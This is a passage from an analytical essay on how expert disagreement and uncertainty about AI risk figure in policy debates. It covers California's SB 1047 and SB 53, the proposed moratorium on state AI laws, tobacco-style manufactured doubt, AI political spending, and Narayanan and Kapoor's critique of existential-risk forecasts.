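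John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote "You must be kidding" in an X post that Axios quoted. He objected that policymakers were supposed to act "before they have any idea what they're doing", and said he was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine. On a podcast from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he said that economists are terrible at understanding completely new technologies, and that the organisers had admitted they did not know what AI would do while demanding to steer it. He argued that "you have to wait and see" and that governments could respond to problems in the labour market if and when they occurred.

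Cochrane gave three other reasons against regulation that don't depend on uncertainty about AI's effects on jobs. A regulator with the power to approve AI models before release would use it to censor them. Large AI companies have spent heavily on models that lose their value within months, so they have a motive to support rules that keep competitors out. The United States can slow the technology down at home but not in China.

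Cochrane was also less agnostic than "wait and see" suggests. He expected productivity to rise slowly and workers to find new jobs, as they had after the printing press, the steam engine and the tractor. When the host, Ryan Bourne, asked about the decline in entry-level employment, Cochrane conceded that this time might be different but offered other explanations, such as graduates being badly prepared for work. His case for waiting rests partly on a forecast that the changes will be gradual enough for governments to react in time. Korinek expects the opposite, and the two differ more over the speed of change than over how uncertain they are.

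DeLong, an economic historian, came closest to asking for agreement before action. His order was "Thought first. Rough consensus second. Action third." He thought the changes might take ten years rather than the thirty that he says have been standard since 1870, but he was not convinced. He also said economists need to know much more about what the technology can do before they can reach judgments. Still, he treated the statement as so slight that he was not sure he would have refused to sign it.

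None of these three rested the case on a survey of forecasters. The journalists used the spread of forecasts more than the economists did. The newsletter Platformer, quoted in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), noted that the statement came a month after the *Wall Street Journal* survey in which economists had split over jobs. The analyst Larry Dignan, in Constellation Research's *The "We Must Act Now" AI Job Displacement Letter Is Mostly Alarm-Ringing* (2026), cited the signatories' own "could" and "may" as a reason to think it too early for guardrails. This cautious wording had let both sceptics and enthusiasts sign the statement.

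### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

Two years earlier, California had debated a much more specific proposal, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. The bill would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to assess whether such a model could help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and to put safeguards in place before releasing it.

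In June 2024 staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) wrote that although "the future is unclear", there was an evident need to respond to the potential harms now. In support, they quoted the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which acknowledged "significant uncertainty" about the future of AI but warned that rules made after concrete harms appear would almost certainly come too late. They also cited two open letters from 2023. One called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The other, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Open letters show that some well-informed people are worried, but they are weak evidence of how experts as a whole are divided, because nobody counts those who decline to sign.

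The committee's staff treated technical uncertainty as a reason for flexibility. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, roughly ten times as many as the most advanced models of the day had used. The staff wrote that such models might turn out to be harmless and smaller ones dangerous. The committee therefore proposed letting a new state agency change the threshold starting in 2027.

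Two letters written on 7 August 2024 set out the opposing cases. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) supported the bill. They accepted that the exact nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but said they were confident that the risks were "probable and significant enough" to justify safety testing and basic precautions. They added that some catastrophic risks might emerge within years rather than decades. They also argued that if these dangers were science fiction, as some investors claimed, companies should not object to being held accountable for preventing them.

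The other letter, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), came from Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives. Lofgren argued that the bill was aimed at "hypothetical existential risks" when there was little scientific evidence that advanced models caused mass casualties, and ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She also argued that nobody had yet developed the standard tests that developers would need to comply. She asked the legislature to put the bill aside for further study, though she supported its protections for whistleblowers.

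Lofgren also had an answer, in effect, to the point about science fiction. The bill could be expensive even if the dangers were imaginary, because developers who were liable for what strangers did with their models might stop publishing ones that others can download and build on. She cited Meta's decision not to release some advanced models in Europe as evidence that companies do hold products back. So an industry can reasonably object to liability for an imaginary risk if proving that it is imaginary costs a lot. Whether SB 1047 would have cost much depended on its provisions, which supporters thought very light because the bill required no licence and let companies assess their own risks.

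Other opponents made similar arguments. The AI researcher Andrew Ng told KQED, a public broadcaster, that the bill regulated "hypothetical risks" rather than concrete risks from the technology's uses. Fortune (2024) listed Ng, Yann LeCun and the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li among the critics, and summarised the opponents' objections as vague wording, fear of liability, harm to start-ups and open-source developers, and the chance that China would take the lead. LeCun and Hinton have very different views of where AI is heading, which probably influenced their positions on the bill, but Fortune did not report this disagreement among the objections.

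Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve" and wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He did not propose waiting until experts agreed. His main objection was to the bill's threshold. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest ones, and that the bill applied strict standards to large systems even for basic functions, without considering whether they were used in risky settings. He also worried about curtailing innovation, and refused to settle for a solution not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

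Newsom's veto message comes closest to forecasting when it calls for a "trajectory analysis", a study of where AI is heading. He was asking for a better-founded forecast, and did not cite disagreement among existing ones. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a release from his office, Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked empirical evidence "patently absurd". The release cited a survey in which 70% of AI researchers wanted AI research to prioritise safety more, and 73% expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI reaching dangerous groups. These results show broad support for taking the subject seriously, but they don't measure how likely the researchers thought a catastrophe was, since two people who both want more safety research may have risk estimates a hundred times apart.

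Newsom then asked three academics and policy experts, including Li, to lead a report on how the state should govern the most advanced models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* finally made experts' disagreement an explicit premise. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote that "experts disagree on the probability of these risks" but that California would nonetheless need ways to govern the technology. According to the report, some experts thought that risks such as AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control were decades away, while others thought society-wide harm could come within months.

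Bommasani and colleagues took the idea of an "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by 96 experts led by Bengio. Measures taken early on thin evidence may be useless or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared. They recommended policies that would produce evidence, including public disclosure by developers, access for outside researchers and a system for reporting harmful incidents. They neither supported nor opposed any particular bill. They also rejected the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence, since people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without seeing one explode.

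The report's reasoning is easier to defend than the simpler claim that disagreement justifies regulation. If experts differ because they lack information that companies have, disclosure could reduce the disagreement, and it would be useful whichever side is right. Judging by the 2023 collaboration between sceptics and concerned experts, it would probably settle only some of the dispute. The report added that the case for concern about weapons and loss of control had grown since its March 2025 draft. Anthropic, for instance, had put extra safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that they were needed.

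Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, exactly a year after the veto. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) credited the experts' report with providing a roadmap to regulate "prudently and proactively". He wrote about balancing innovation with safety and the lack of national standards, but didn't repeat the report's remark that experts disagree.

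Some supporters of SB 53 cited agreement instead. In a release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who had also signed the letter for SB 1047, said that AI researchers and the heads of the big AI companies agree that AI "could potentially cause catastrophes" fairly soon. Because of the words "could potentially," people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% can both agree with this claim. It is therefore compatible with all the disagreement that Bommasani and colleagues described.

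### The attempt to bar state AI laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years by adding a moratorium to President Trump's budget bill. The House passed the bill with the moratorium in May. Supporters such as Senator Ted Cruz mainly argued that fifty different sets of rules would burden American companies competing with China. Their case did not depend on experts disagreeing about AI or on the risks being small.

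Opponents of the moratorium also cited uncertainty. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican representative, said she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the moratorium, which she opposed because nobody could know what AI would be capable of in ten years. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that Jonathan Skrmetti, the Republican attorney general of Tennessee, objected that the moratorium would weaken existing state laws and the ability to confront "as-yet unknown future challenges from AI". He acknowledged that too much regulation and competition from China were also risks.

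Greene and Skrmetti shared Cochrane's premise that nobody knows what AI will do, but used it against a policy that many opponents of regulation wanted. Cochrane argued against writing rules before anyone understands the problem, while Greene and Skrmetti argued against promising not to write any for ten years. The arguments are consistent because both proposals would have committed governments early.

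In the same debate, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in a June 2025 *New York Times* essay that a ten-year ban was too blunt because AI could change the world fundamentally within two years. This argument requires only some chance that the short timeline is right, not disagreement among forecasters, but it is much less pressing for anyone who expects such changes around 2050.

Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed on 30 June to shorten the ban to five years and clarify its exemptions. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* welcomed the deal, but Blackburn abandoned it within a day. In a floor speech reported by the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, she said Congress had "proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology" while the states had passed laws. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on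 State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Blackburn's argument was about which level of government is able to legislate, so the vote should not be read as the Senate's judgment of how dangerous AI is.

In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He again cited the burden of fifty different regimes, especially on start-ups, and the goal of American dominance in AI. He also objected to state laws that, in the administration's view, push companies to build ideological bias into their models. He did not cite disagreement among forecasters.

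### Europe, Britain and China

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. For most of these systems, the delay would be up to 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. The Commission proposed it because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late and some countries had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the rules. It also wanted to cut companies' costs. Late standards have nothing to do with anyone's forecast of AI timelines or risks, though people sometimes cite the delay as evidence that Europe has lost confidence in warnings about AI.

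In a speech in October 2023, shortly before the first international AI safety summit, the British prime minister Rishi Sunak said there was a real debate about whether people might lose control of AI. Some experts thought it would never happen, he said, but if it did, however unlikely that was, the consequences would be incredibly serious. He announced a government institute to test AI models, but said Britain would not rush to regulate because it was hard to write sensible laws for something people did not yet fully understand. Sunak thus used uncertainty to justify both spending money on research and postponing laws. These positions are compatible if the government will use the research to decide when to legislate, though he did not say what finding would be enough.

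At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, said that balancing development and security urgently required further agreement across society. He proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. Like DeLong, Li treated consensus as still to be reached, but the question he raised was how much safety to trade for development, which is largely about values.

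### Recurring forms of appeal

The table sorts these arguments by the reason each speaker gave. Only the speakers in the first three rows cited disagreement among experts as their reason, and in Li's case the disagreement was over priorities.

| Form of appeal | Case | Conclusion drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Experts disagree, so adopt rules that produce evidence | Bommasani and colleagues, 2025 | Require disclosure and incident reporting |
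| Experts disagree, but the worst case is very serious | Sunak, 2023 | Fund testing now, legislate later |
| Consensus has to come first | DeLong, 2026; Li Qiang, 2025 | Think before acting (DeLong); build agreement and cooperate internationally (Li) |
| Nobody can see what is coming, so prepare | Korinek and Spence, 2026 | Build institutions before the effects are clear |
| Nobody can see what is coming, so wait | Cochrane and, on the economy, Smith, 2026 | Respond to problems as they appear |
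| Nobody can see what is coming, so keep the power to act | Greene and Skrmetti, 2025 | Reject a ten-year ban on state laws |
| There is too little evidence of harm | Lofgren on SB 1047, 2024 | Put the bill aside for further study |
| The analysis behind the rule is inadequate | Newsom's veto of SB 1047, 2024 | Commission a report, then legislate |
| Experts agree that the danger is real | Russell on SB 53, 2025 | Pass the bill |
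| Rules would cost too much or help China | Supporters of the moratorium on state laws, 2025 | Bar or challenge state laws |
| The means of complying are not ready | European Commission, 2025 | Postpone the duties |

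## Manufactured doubt and exaggerated alarm

Manufactured doubt means paying for disagreement, or amplifying existing disagreement, to postpone regulation. Companies have done this with the dangers of cigarettes and coal, because doubt about a danger can delay rules against it for years. People who say that nobody knows what AI will do usually seem sincere, but some critics think AI companies are starting to manufacture doubt. Others suspect that companies and campaigners exaggerate the danger, either for attention or to obtain rules that hurt competitors.

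### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Two American surgeons reported a link between smoking and lung cancer in 1939, and stronger evidence followed in 1950. In 1954 the heads of the biggest US cigarette companies and a public relations executive, John W. Hill, founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that Hill convinced them it was better to fund science than to shun it. They could then pay researchers who doubted the link and keep a controversy going.

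Marketing staff at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson described the strategy bluntly in 1969, when they proposed putting text that defended smoking into cigarette advertisements. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* quotes them as saying "Doubt is our product", since doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. The company didn't have to convince anyone that cigarettes were safe, because a smoker who thought the question was still open could carry on smoking. Brown & Williamson later tested such advertisements for its KOOL brand on focus groups.

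Fossil-fuel companies took a similar approach. In testimony published by the Senate Budget Committee, the researcher Geoffrey Supran quoted Exxon's aim in 1988–89 to "emphasize the uncertainty" in climate science, and a 1991 plan by coal and electricity companies to present global warming as "theory (not fact)". In 1998, a few months after governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol, staff from Exxon, Chevron and the utility Southern Company helped draft the *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association. The plan defined victory as the point when average citizens recognised uncertainties in climate science, and it included public surveys before and during the campaign to measure progress.

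Some of the uncertainty was real. Scientists had not yet narrowed their range for climate sensitivity, so the companies could truthfully say that the amount of warming was uncertain and let people conclude that scientists doubted there would be any.

The sociologist William Freudenburg and two colleagues explained in *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)* (2008) that science almost never proves a claim beyond doubt. Anyone who can persuade an agency not to regulate until it is certain can therefore block most rules, often for decades, without winning a scientific argument.

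Freudenburg's essay *SCAMming environmental policy* opens with an example from two consecutive days in December 2004. First, a US task force recommended keeping the import of prescription drugs from Canada illegal because it "could not be sure" the drugs would be safe. The next day, the Forest Service decided it could not be sure that logging would harm the environment, and dropped a requirement for environmental impact statements in its forest plans. Uncertainty alone could have supported either allowing or restricting each activity, but the task force put the burden of proof on people who wanted to import drugs, and the Forest Service put it on people who wanted to protect forests.

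### Whether perceived disagreement changes minds

Paying for doubt makes sense only if people are less willing to support rules when they think experts disagree. The best-known experiments on this are about the environment. For *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (2014), Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen surveyed about 1,000 Americans and told them different things about how much scientists agreed. Even modest dissent lowered support for environmental policy.

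Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested the opposite message in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015). Their 1,104 American participants guessed what share of climate scientists accept that humans are causing climate change, and most then read that the figure is 97%. Among those who read it, the average guess rose by about 13 percentage points, but support for public action rose by only a point or two on a 100-point scale. The psychologist and lawyer Dan Kahan reanalysed the data in 2017 and argued that even this small rise was illusory, because support among people who read the message did not differ significantly from support in the control group.

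So it is fairly easy to change what people think experts believe, and much harder to change which policies they want. Neither experiment was about AI, where campaigners have no figure comparable to the 97% to quote. Opinion about AI may also depend on concerns that have little to do with when AGI will arrive. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, mainly because of the environment and their quality of life.

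Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021), in *The science of spin*, compared the methods of the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, a pesticide maker and a climate-sceptic think tank, and found that these groups targeted scientists, officials and courts as well as the public. A single legislator who wants a reason to vote no may matter more than a small shift in a national poll.

### Scepticism about AI as a political tool

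In 2018, the risk researcher Seth Baum asked whether companies might use scepticism about superintelligence to avoid regulation. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which seeks better understanding, from politicised scepticism, which serves some other goal. Baum took no side on whether the sceptics were right, and found only hints of politicised scepticism. Some computer scientists seemed to play superintelligence down to protect their field, which had lost much of its British funding after a critical report in 1973. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company had also expressed scepticism. But of 45 projects trying to build AGI, only two dismissed the risks.

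Baum still expected that politicised scepticism about AI would work unusually well if anyone tried it. Those who understand the technology best often work for the companies that build it, as if the agronomists who grow tobacco also studied cancer. Many computer scientists were already sceptical without being paid to be, so a company would only have to quote them. Researchers also can't study superintelligence before it exists, whereas climate scientists can start from basic physics. This is partly why Baum thought AI experts were less likely to reach a consensus.

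By 2025 calls for "evidence-based" AI policy had become common. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that such calls can repeat the "Deny and Delay Playbook", in which an industry insists that there isn't yet enough evidence to act. The paper relies on *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), in which the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway follow this approach through the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. It also asks readers to guess the sources of three unlabelled quotations. One is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from Fred Singer, who wrote in 1990 that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action". The third is from the 2024 letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed California's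 SB 1047.

The similar wording is weak evidence of bad faith, because a sincere doubter and a paid one would say the same thing. The quotations show that "wait for evidence" was bad advice in 1965 and 1990, when the evidence was already good, but not how good the evidence was in 2024.

Casper and colleagues have a stronger point about disclosure. Seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that policies that commit governments heavily should meet a high standard of evidence. Five of them, including a vice-president at Meta and several company founders, had undeclared ties to companies that AI rules might affect. The researchers later added a note saying that some authors had other affiliations, without saying which.

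Fei-Fei Li was one of the five, and Rishi Bommasani was the first author. Both later worked on the report that Governor Newsom commissioned after his veto, which recommended that developers disclose more. That would be unlikely if the undisclosed ties were a sign of a plan to stall. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as one camp. They also accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone rules about what developers may do with AI, but not rules requiring them to document and report their work.

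### The charge of exaggerated alarm

A company can gain from warning about its own product. The warning implies that the product is powerful, which appeals to investors, and it makes the company look responsible. Baum compared this to "greenwashing", in which a company advertises its concern for the environment to improve its reputation.

The more serious accusation is regulatory capture, that large AI companies stress the danger to obtain rules that hurt their competitors more than themselves. A safety rule that costs every developer $2 million a year would take 0.02% of revenue from a company that makes $10 billion and 10% from a start-up that makes $20 million. Liability for misuse would similarly fall hardest on developers who publish their models for anyone to download, because they can't cut off a user who misbehaves, as a company that keeps its models on its own servers can.

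The accusation that large AI companies invent dangers to win rules that help them fits some rules much better than others. Requiring every AI developer to hold a licence would burden small firms most. SB 1047's cost threshold would have exempted most start-ups' own models, but it would not have protected start-ups that relied on large open models. Even when a rule helps a large company, that doesn't show the company invented the danger.

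The fear of AI also began well before any company could profit from it. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design ever better machines. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), replying to the writer Ted Chiang, points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the modern version, and that David Chalmers and Stephen Hawking endorsed it before technology executives did. This history counters the claim that Silicon Valley made the worry up, though some executives may now find it useful.

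Hype can mislead governments even when nobody intends it to. A 2023 Carnegie Endowment commentary argued that AI was developing more gradually than many people thought, and that scientists' ingenuity deserved the credit for discoveries attributed to AI. AI's mathematical results in 2026 have made the point about discoveries much less convincing. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Congress in 2024 that people in policy often dismiss talk of AGI as science fiction or a marketing ploy, while engineers at the big companies treat it as an entirely serious goal.

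Expressing concern about a danger can also delay regulation. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document, written for a British tobacco company, which shows that cigarette makers knew their voluntary codes were ineffective and promoted them to head off binding rules. An AI company that publicly accepts the danger and offers promises in place of laws could be doing the same. Outsiders can look for evidence of this by checking whether the company keeps its promises and whether it opposes laws that would make them binding, which is easier than judging its motives.

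### What the spending records show

AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the November 2026 US elections, according to Campaign Legal Center. Much of it went to two rival networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) and Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which tracks campaign filings, identify the main donors. Axios reported the networks' fundraising totals in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* reported how much Anthropic gave.

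| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | One federal framework that overrides stricter state rules | Tighter regulation, and no federal ban on state AI laws |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, investors, $50 million; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million |
| What it says it has raised | More than $140 million by April 2026 | More than $80 million by June 2026 |
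| Affiliate that can keep donors secret | Build American AI | Public First Action |

Sledge reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on a single New York candidate, Alex Bores, who favours AI safety rules. Anthropic's money may not have paid for any of this. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) described the company's first gift as support for candidates, but Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending its money on elections.

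Both sides also hide some of their funding. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises the pro-regulation side for routing election money through a group that does not have to name its donors, and notes that Leading the Future, on the opposing side, has such a group too. Filings account for only $80.8 million of the $140 million that Leading the Future and its affiliates say they have raised. The rest may be pledges or money held by Build American AI.

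Spending on lobbyists is also rising. Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Established companies still spend more. Meta led the big technology firms with $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Anthropic's lobbyists worked on AI safety standards, among other subjects. This could be evidence of regulatory capture, but a company that believed its own warnings would lobby on the same subject.

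The records show who wants which rules, but they contain little sign of anyone paying to spread doubt about AI's dangers. Leading the Future mainly calls for federal rules in place of state ones. The closest parallel to the tobacco strategy is a report in Fortune (2025) that the network would also help counter the case for regulation made by researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Baum observed in 2018 that sceptics of superintelligence weren't running advertising campaigns. By October 2025 Build American AI was planning a multimillion-dollar campaign, but Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described the campaign's subject as the industry's legislative agenda.

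### How well the comparison fits

Goldberg and Vandenberg define manufactured doubt as deliberately misrepresenting "knowable facts". Cigarette makers did this when they disputed the evidence they had of measured deaths. Nobody can know yet whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, so someone who gives that a low probability isn't misrepresenting a fact.

The disagreement among forecasters also looks sincere. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters, most of whom had no obvious stake in an AI company, were far less worried than AI experts. AI companies are divided too, with OpenAI's president funding one network and Anthropic supporting the other. If the large developers were using fear to suppress competition, we would expect them to want the same rules.

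Money could still influence sincere people. In Field's survey, academics and people in industry gave similar answers when asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated. This is weak evidence that working for a company makes little difference, because academics often have ties to industry too. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which most of the computer science academics examined had received money from big technology companies or worked for them.

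The tobacco comparison works better for harms that people can already measure. Jacob Helberg, an adviser on technology policy, called rules against AI discrimination a solution to a problem that "really doesn't exist". Casper and colleagues cite several studies that found subtle bias in language models even after developers had trained them not to express it openly. Researchers can already investigate whether that bias harms people in, say, hiring. Someone who denies the problem without looking at the evidence resembles the cigarette companies more than a forecaster with a low risk estimate does.

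For catastrophic risk, the fossil-fuel campaign is a closer parallel than tobacco because it exploited real uncertainty. An AI company could pay to publicise the most reassuring sincere forecasters without corrupting any of them. The absence of an incriminating memo would be weak evidence against such a campaign, because most of the tobacco industry's secret documents became public only in 1998, under a settlement with 46 states that Smith and McDaniel (2016) describe in *The Policy Dystopia Model*.

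### Telling sincere from strategic appeals

Goldberg and Vandenberg found 28 tactics in five cases and suggest using the list to identify manufactured doubt elsewhere. All five organisations attacked the design of unwelcome studies, recruited reputable supporters, misrepresented data, used exaggerated language and tried to influence government. But the organisations were already notorious, and the comparison included no honest ones. Honest campaigners also recruit reputable supporters and lobby governments, so those tactics can't identify manufactured doubt, though misrepresenting data is much better evidence of it.

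A more useful sign is whether the speaker can name evidence that would change their conclusion. According to the newsletter Transformer, anyone truly committed to evidence-based regulation should offer concrete triggers for action, such as a specified dangerous ability in a model. Likewise, people who want rules now should be able to say what would persuade them to relax those rules. Many participants on both sides of the 2023 collaboration did something similar when they named their cruxes. Cochrane's promise that governments could respond to trouble in the labour market is too vague a trigger to hold anyone to.

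What people do about the evidence they say is missing also helps show whether their doubts are sincere. After his veto, Newsom commissioned the analysis he had asked for and then signed a law, as someone who meant it would. An organisation that asks for more evidence while opposing the disclosure rules that would supply it is harder to believe. Comparing a company's statements to different audiences also helps, since it can't honestly tell investors that AI will soon transform the economy and tell legislators that such predictions are science fiction.

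None of these signs proves bad faith, because many sincere people are vague or inconsistent. A paid advocate may also be right. Calling opponents merchants of doubt, or doom-mongers out for market share, doesn't answer their arguments, and personal attacks are among the 28 tactics that Goldberg and Vandenberg list.

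## The argument for waiting

People who want governments to wait before regulating AI usually give one reason at a time. John Cochrane said that policymakers would be acting before they knew what they were doing, and Zoe Lofgren said that there was too little evidence of harm. A full version of the argument needs five premises:

1. Forecasts of the danger from AI differ by orders of magnitude.
2. Forecasts that differ this much can't justify costly rules.
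3. Early rules are costly and hard to undo.
4. Waiting will bring better information.
5. Little irreversible harm will happen in the meantime.

The first two are about how much to trust the forecasts, and the rest are about timing. Timing would matter even if all forecasters agreed, because a government that knew the risk was exactly 5% would still have to decide whether to act this year or in five years.

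Risk estimates differ by orders of magnitude. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero. Economic forecasts are much closer together, even when they assume rapid AI progress, so the spread of extinction estimates is not a reason to postpone a retraining programme.

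### Narayanan and Kapoor on risk estimates

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that estimates of existential risk from AI can't justify restrictive rules. They hold that a government has to give reasons to the people it restricts, and that it shouldn't limit freedom because of a contested belief that reasonable people can reject. If it stops companies from releasing open AI models, for example, it has to explain to everyone who would have used those models why a speculative danger outweighs their loss.

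They then ask how a forecaster could justify a number to a sceptic. One way is to count past cases, as an insurer does when it estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, the "reference class". Picking a different set of records might change the answer by 20%. Human extinction caused by AI has no such class. People have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none helps to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

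Forecasters can also estimate a risk by reasoning from a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers can estimate how often a catastrophic impact occurs because they have observed thousands of small ones and can model how frequency falls with size. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by assuming that the amount matches the brain's. Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions behind such estimates much less well supported than the ones about asteroids, and those assumptions have no bearing on whether people would lose control of the system.

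A forecaster with neither past cases nor a theory to rely on can still ask for trust on the basis of a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor respond with a thought experiment. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event, and a second also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The second will enormously overestimate some rare events. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better score, an evaluator would have to score about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic rule or about a trillion with the Brier score, two common ways of grading probabilities.

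Those totals depend heavily on the set-up. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which events happen outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, and if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. A determined organiser could ask a thousand questions about rare events, so the lack of a reference class is a bigger obstacle than the number of questions. Nobody could find a thousand events that resemble losing control of a superintelligent machine, and a forecaster's score on other rare events might be a poor guide to their accuracy about AI.

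Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also encourages unsure forecasters to estimate high, because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens. The superforecasters in the tournament don't fit this account well, since they came from the forecasting community and gave the lower estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters may also have reasons to estimate low, but set these aside because they place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom.

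They write that governments should reject restrictions on AI development but adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the danger is negligible. They also think forecasts of AI's abilities or economic effects can be useful to policymakers if the questions are well defined. Their argument supports postponing a ban or a licensing scheme, but not incident reporting.

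### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, then a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defended putting numbers on unprecedented events. She pointed out that people who avoid numbers still make predictions, using words such as "negligible" that readers interpret very differently. Nuclear escalation has no clear reference class, but it is still useful to ask how much the odds would rise if Ukraine tried to retake Crimea. Numbers also show how opinion changes. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion, while commentators were still contradicting one another.

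The Ukraine example is weaker than it looks, because Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works in geopolitics, where news arrives daily and questions are settled within months. Hickman also suggested putting less trust in people whom AI progress regularly surprises. That is sensible for forecasts of progress, but in the tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk.

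One of Hickman's illustrations supports her case better than she may have intended. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand implies a current estimate of at least one in 100,000, ten times what the sceptic said. Readers couldn't have found this mistake if the sceptic had said only "very unlikely".

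A more serious problem is that unreliable forecasts can't support inaction either, as a reader commented under the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is "likely to increase x-risk", which is itself a forecast about an event with no reference class. Someone who discards every estimate of the danger also has to discard the assumption that it is small enough to ignore.

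The remaining part of the argument is the burden of proof, a moral claim about who has to justify themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on whoever wants to restrict freedom, but people exposed to a danger they didn't choose could equally ask the developers to justify it. The more a rule restricts people, the more reasonable it is to demand a well-founded probability before imposing it. So the claim that these forecasts can't justify restrictive rules is a fairly strong argument against a ban but a weak one against requiring developers to publish test results.

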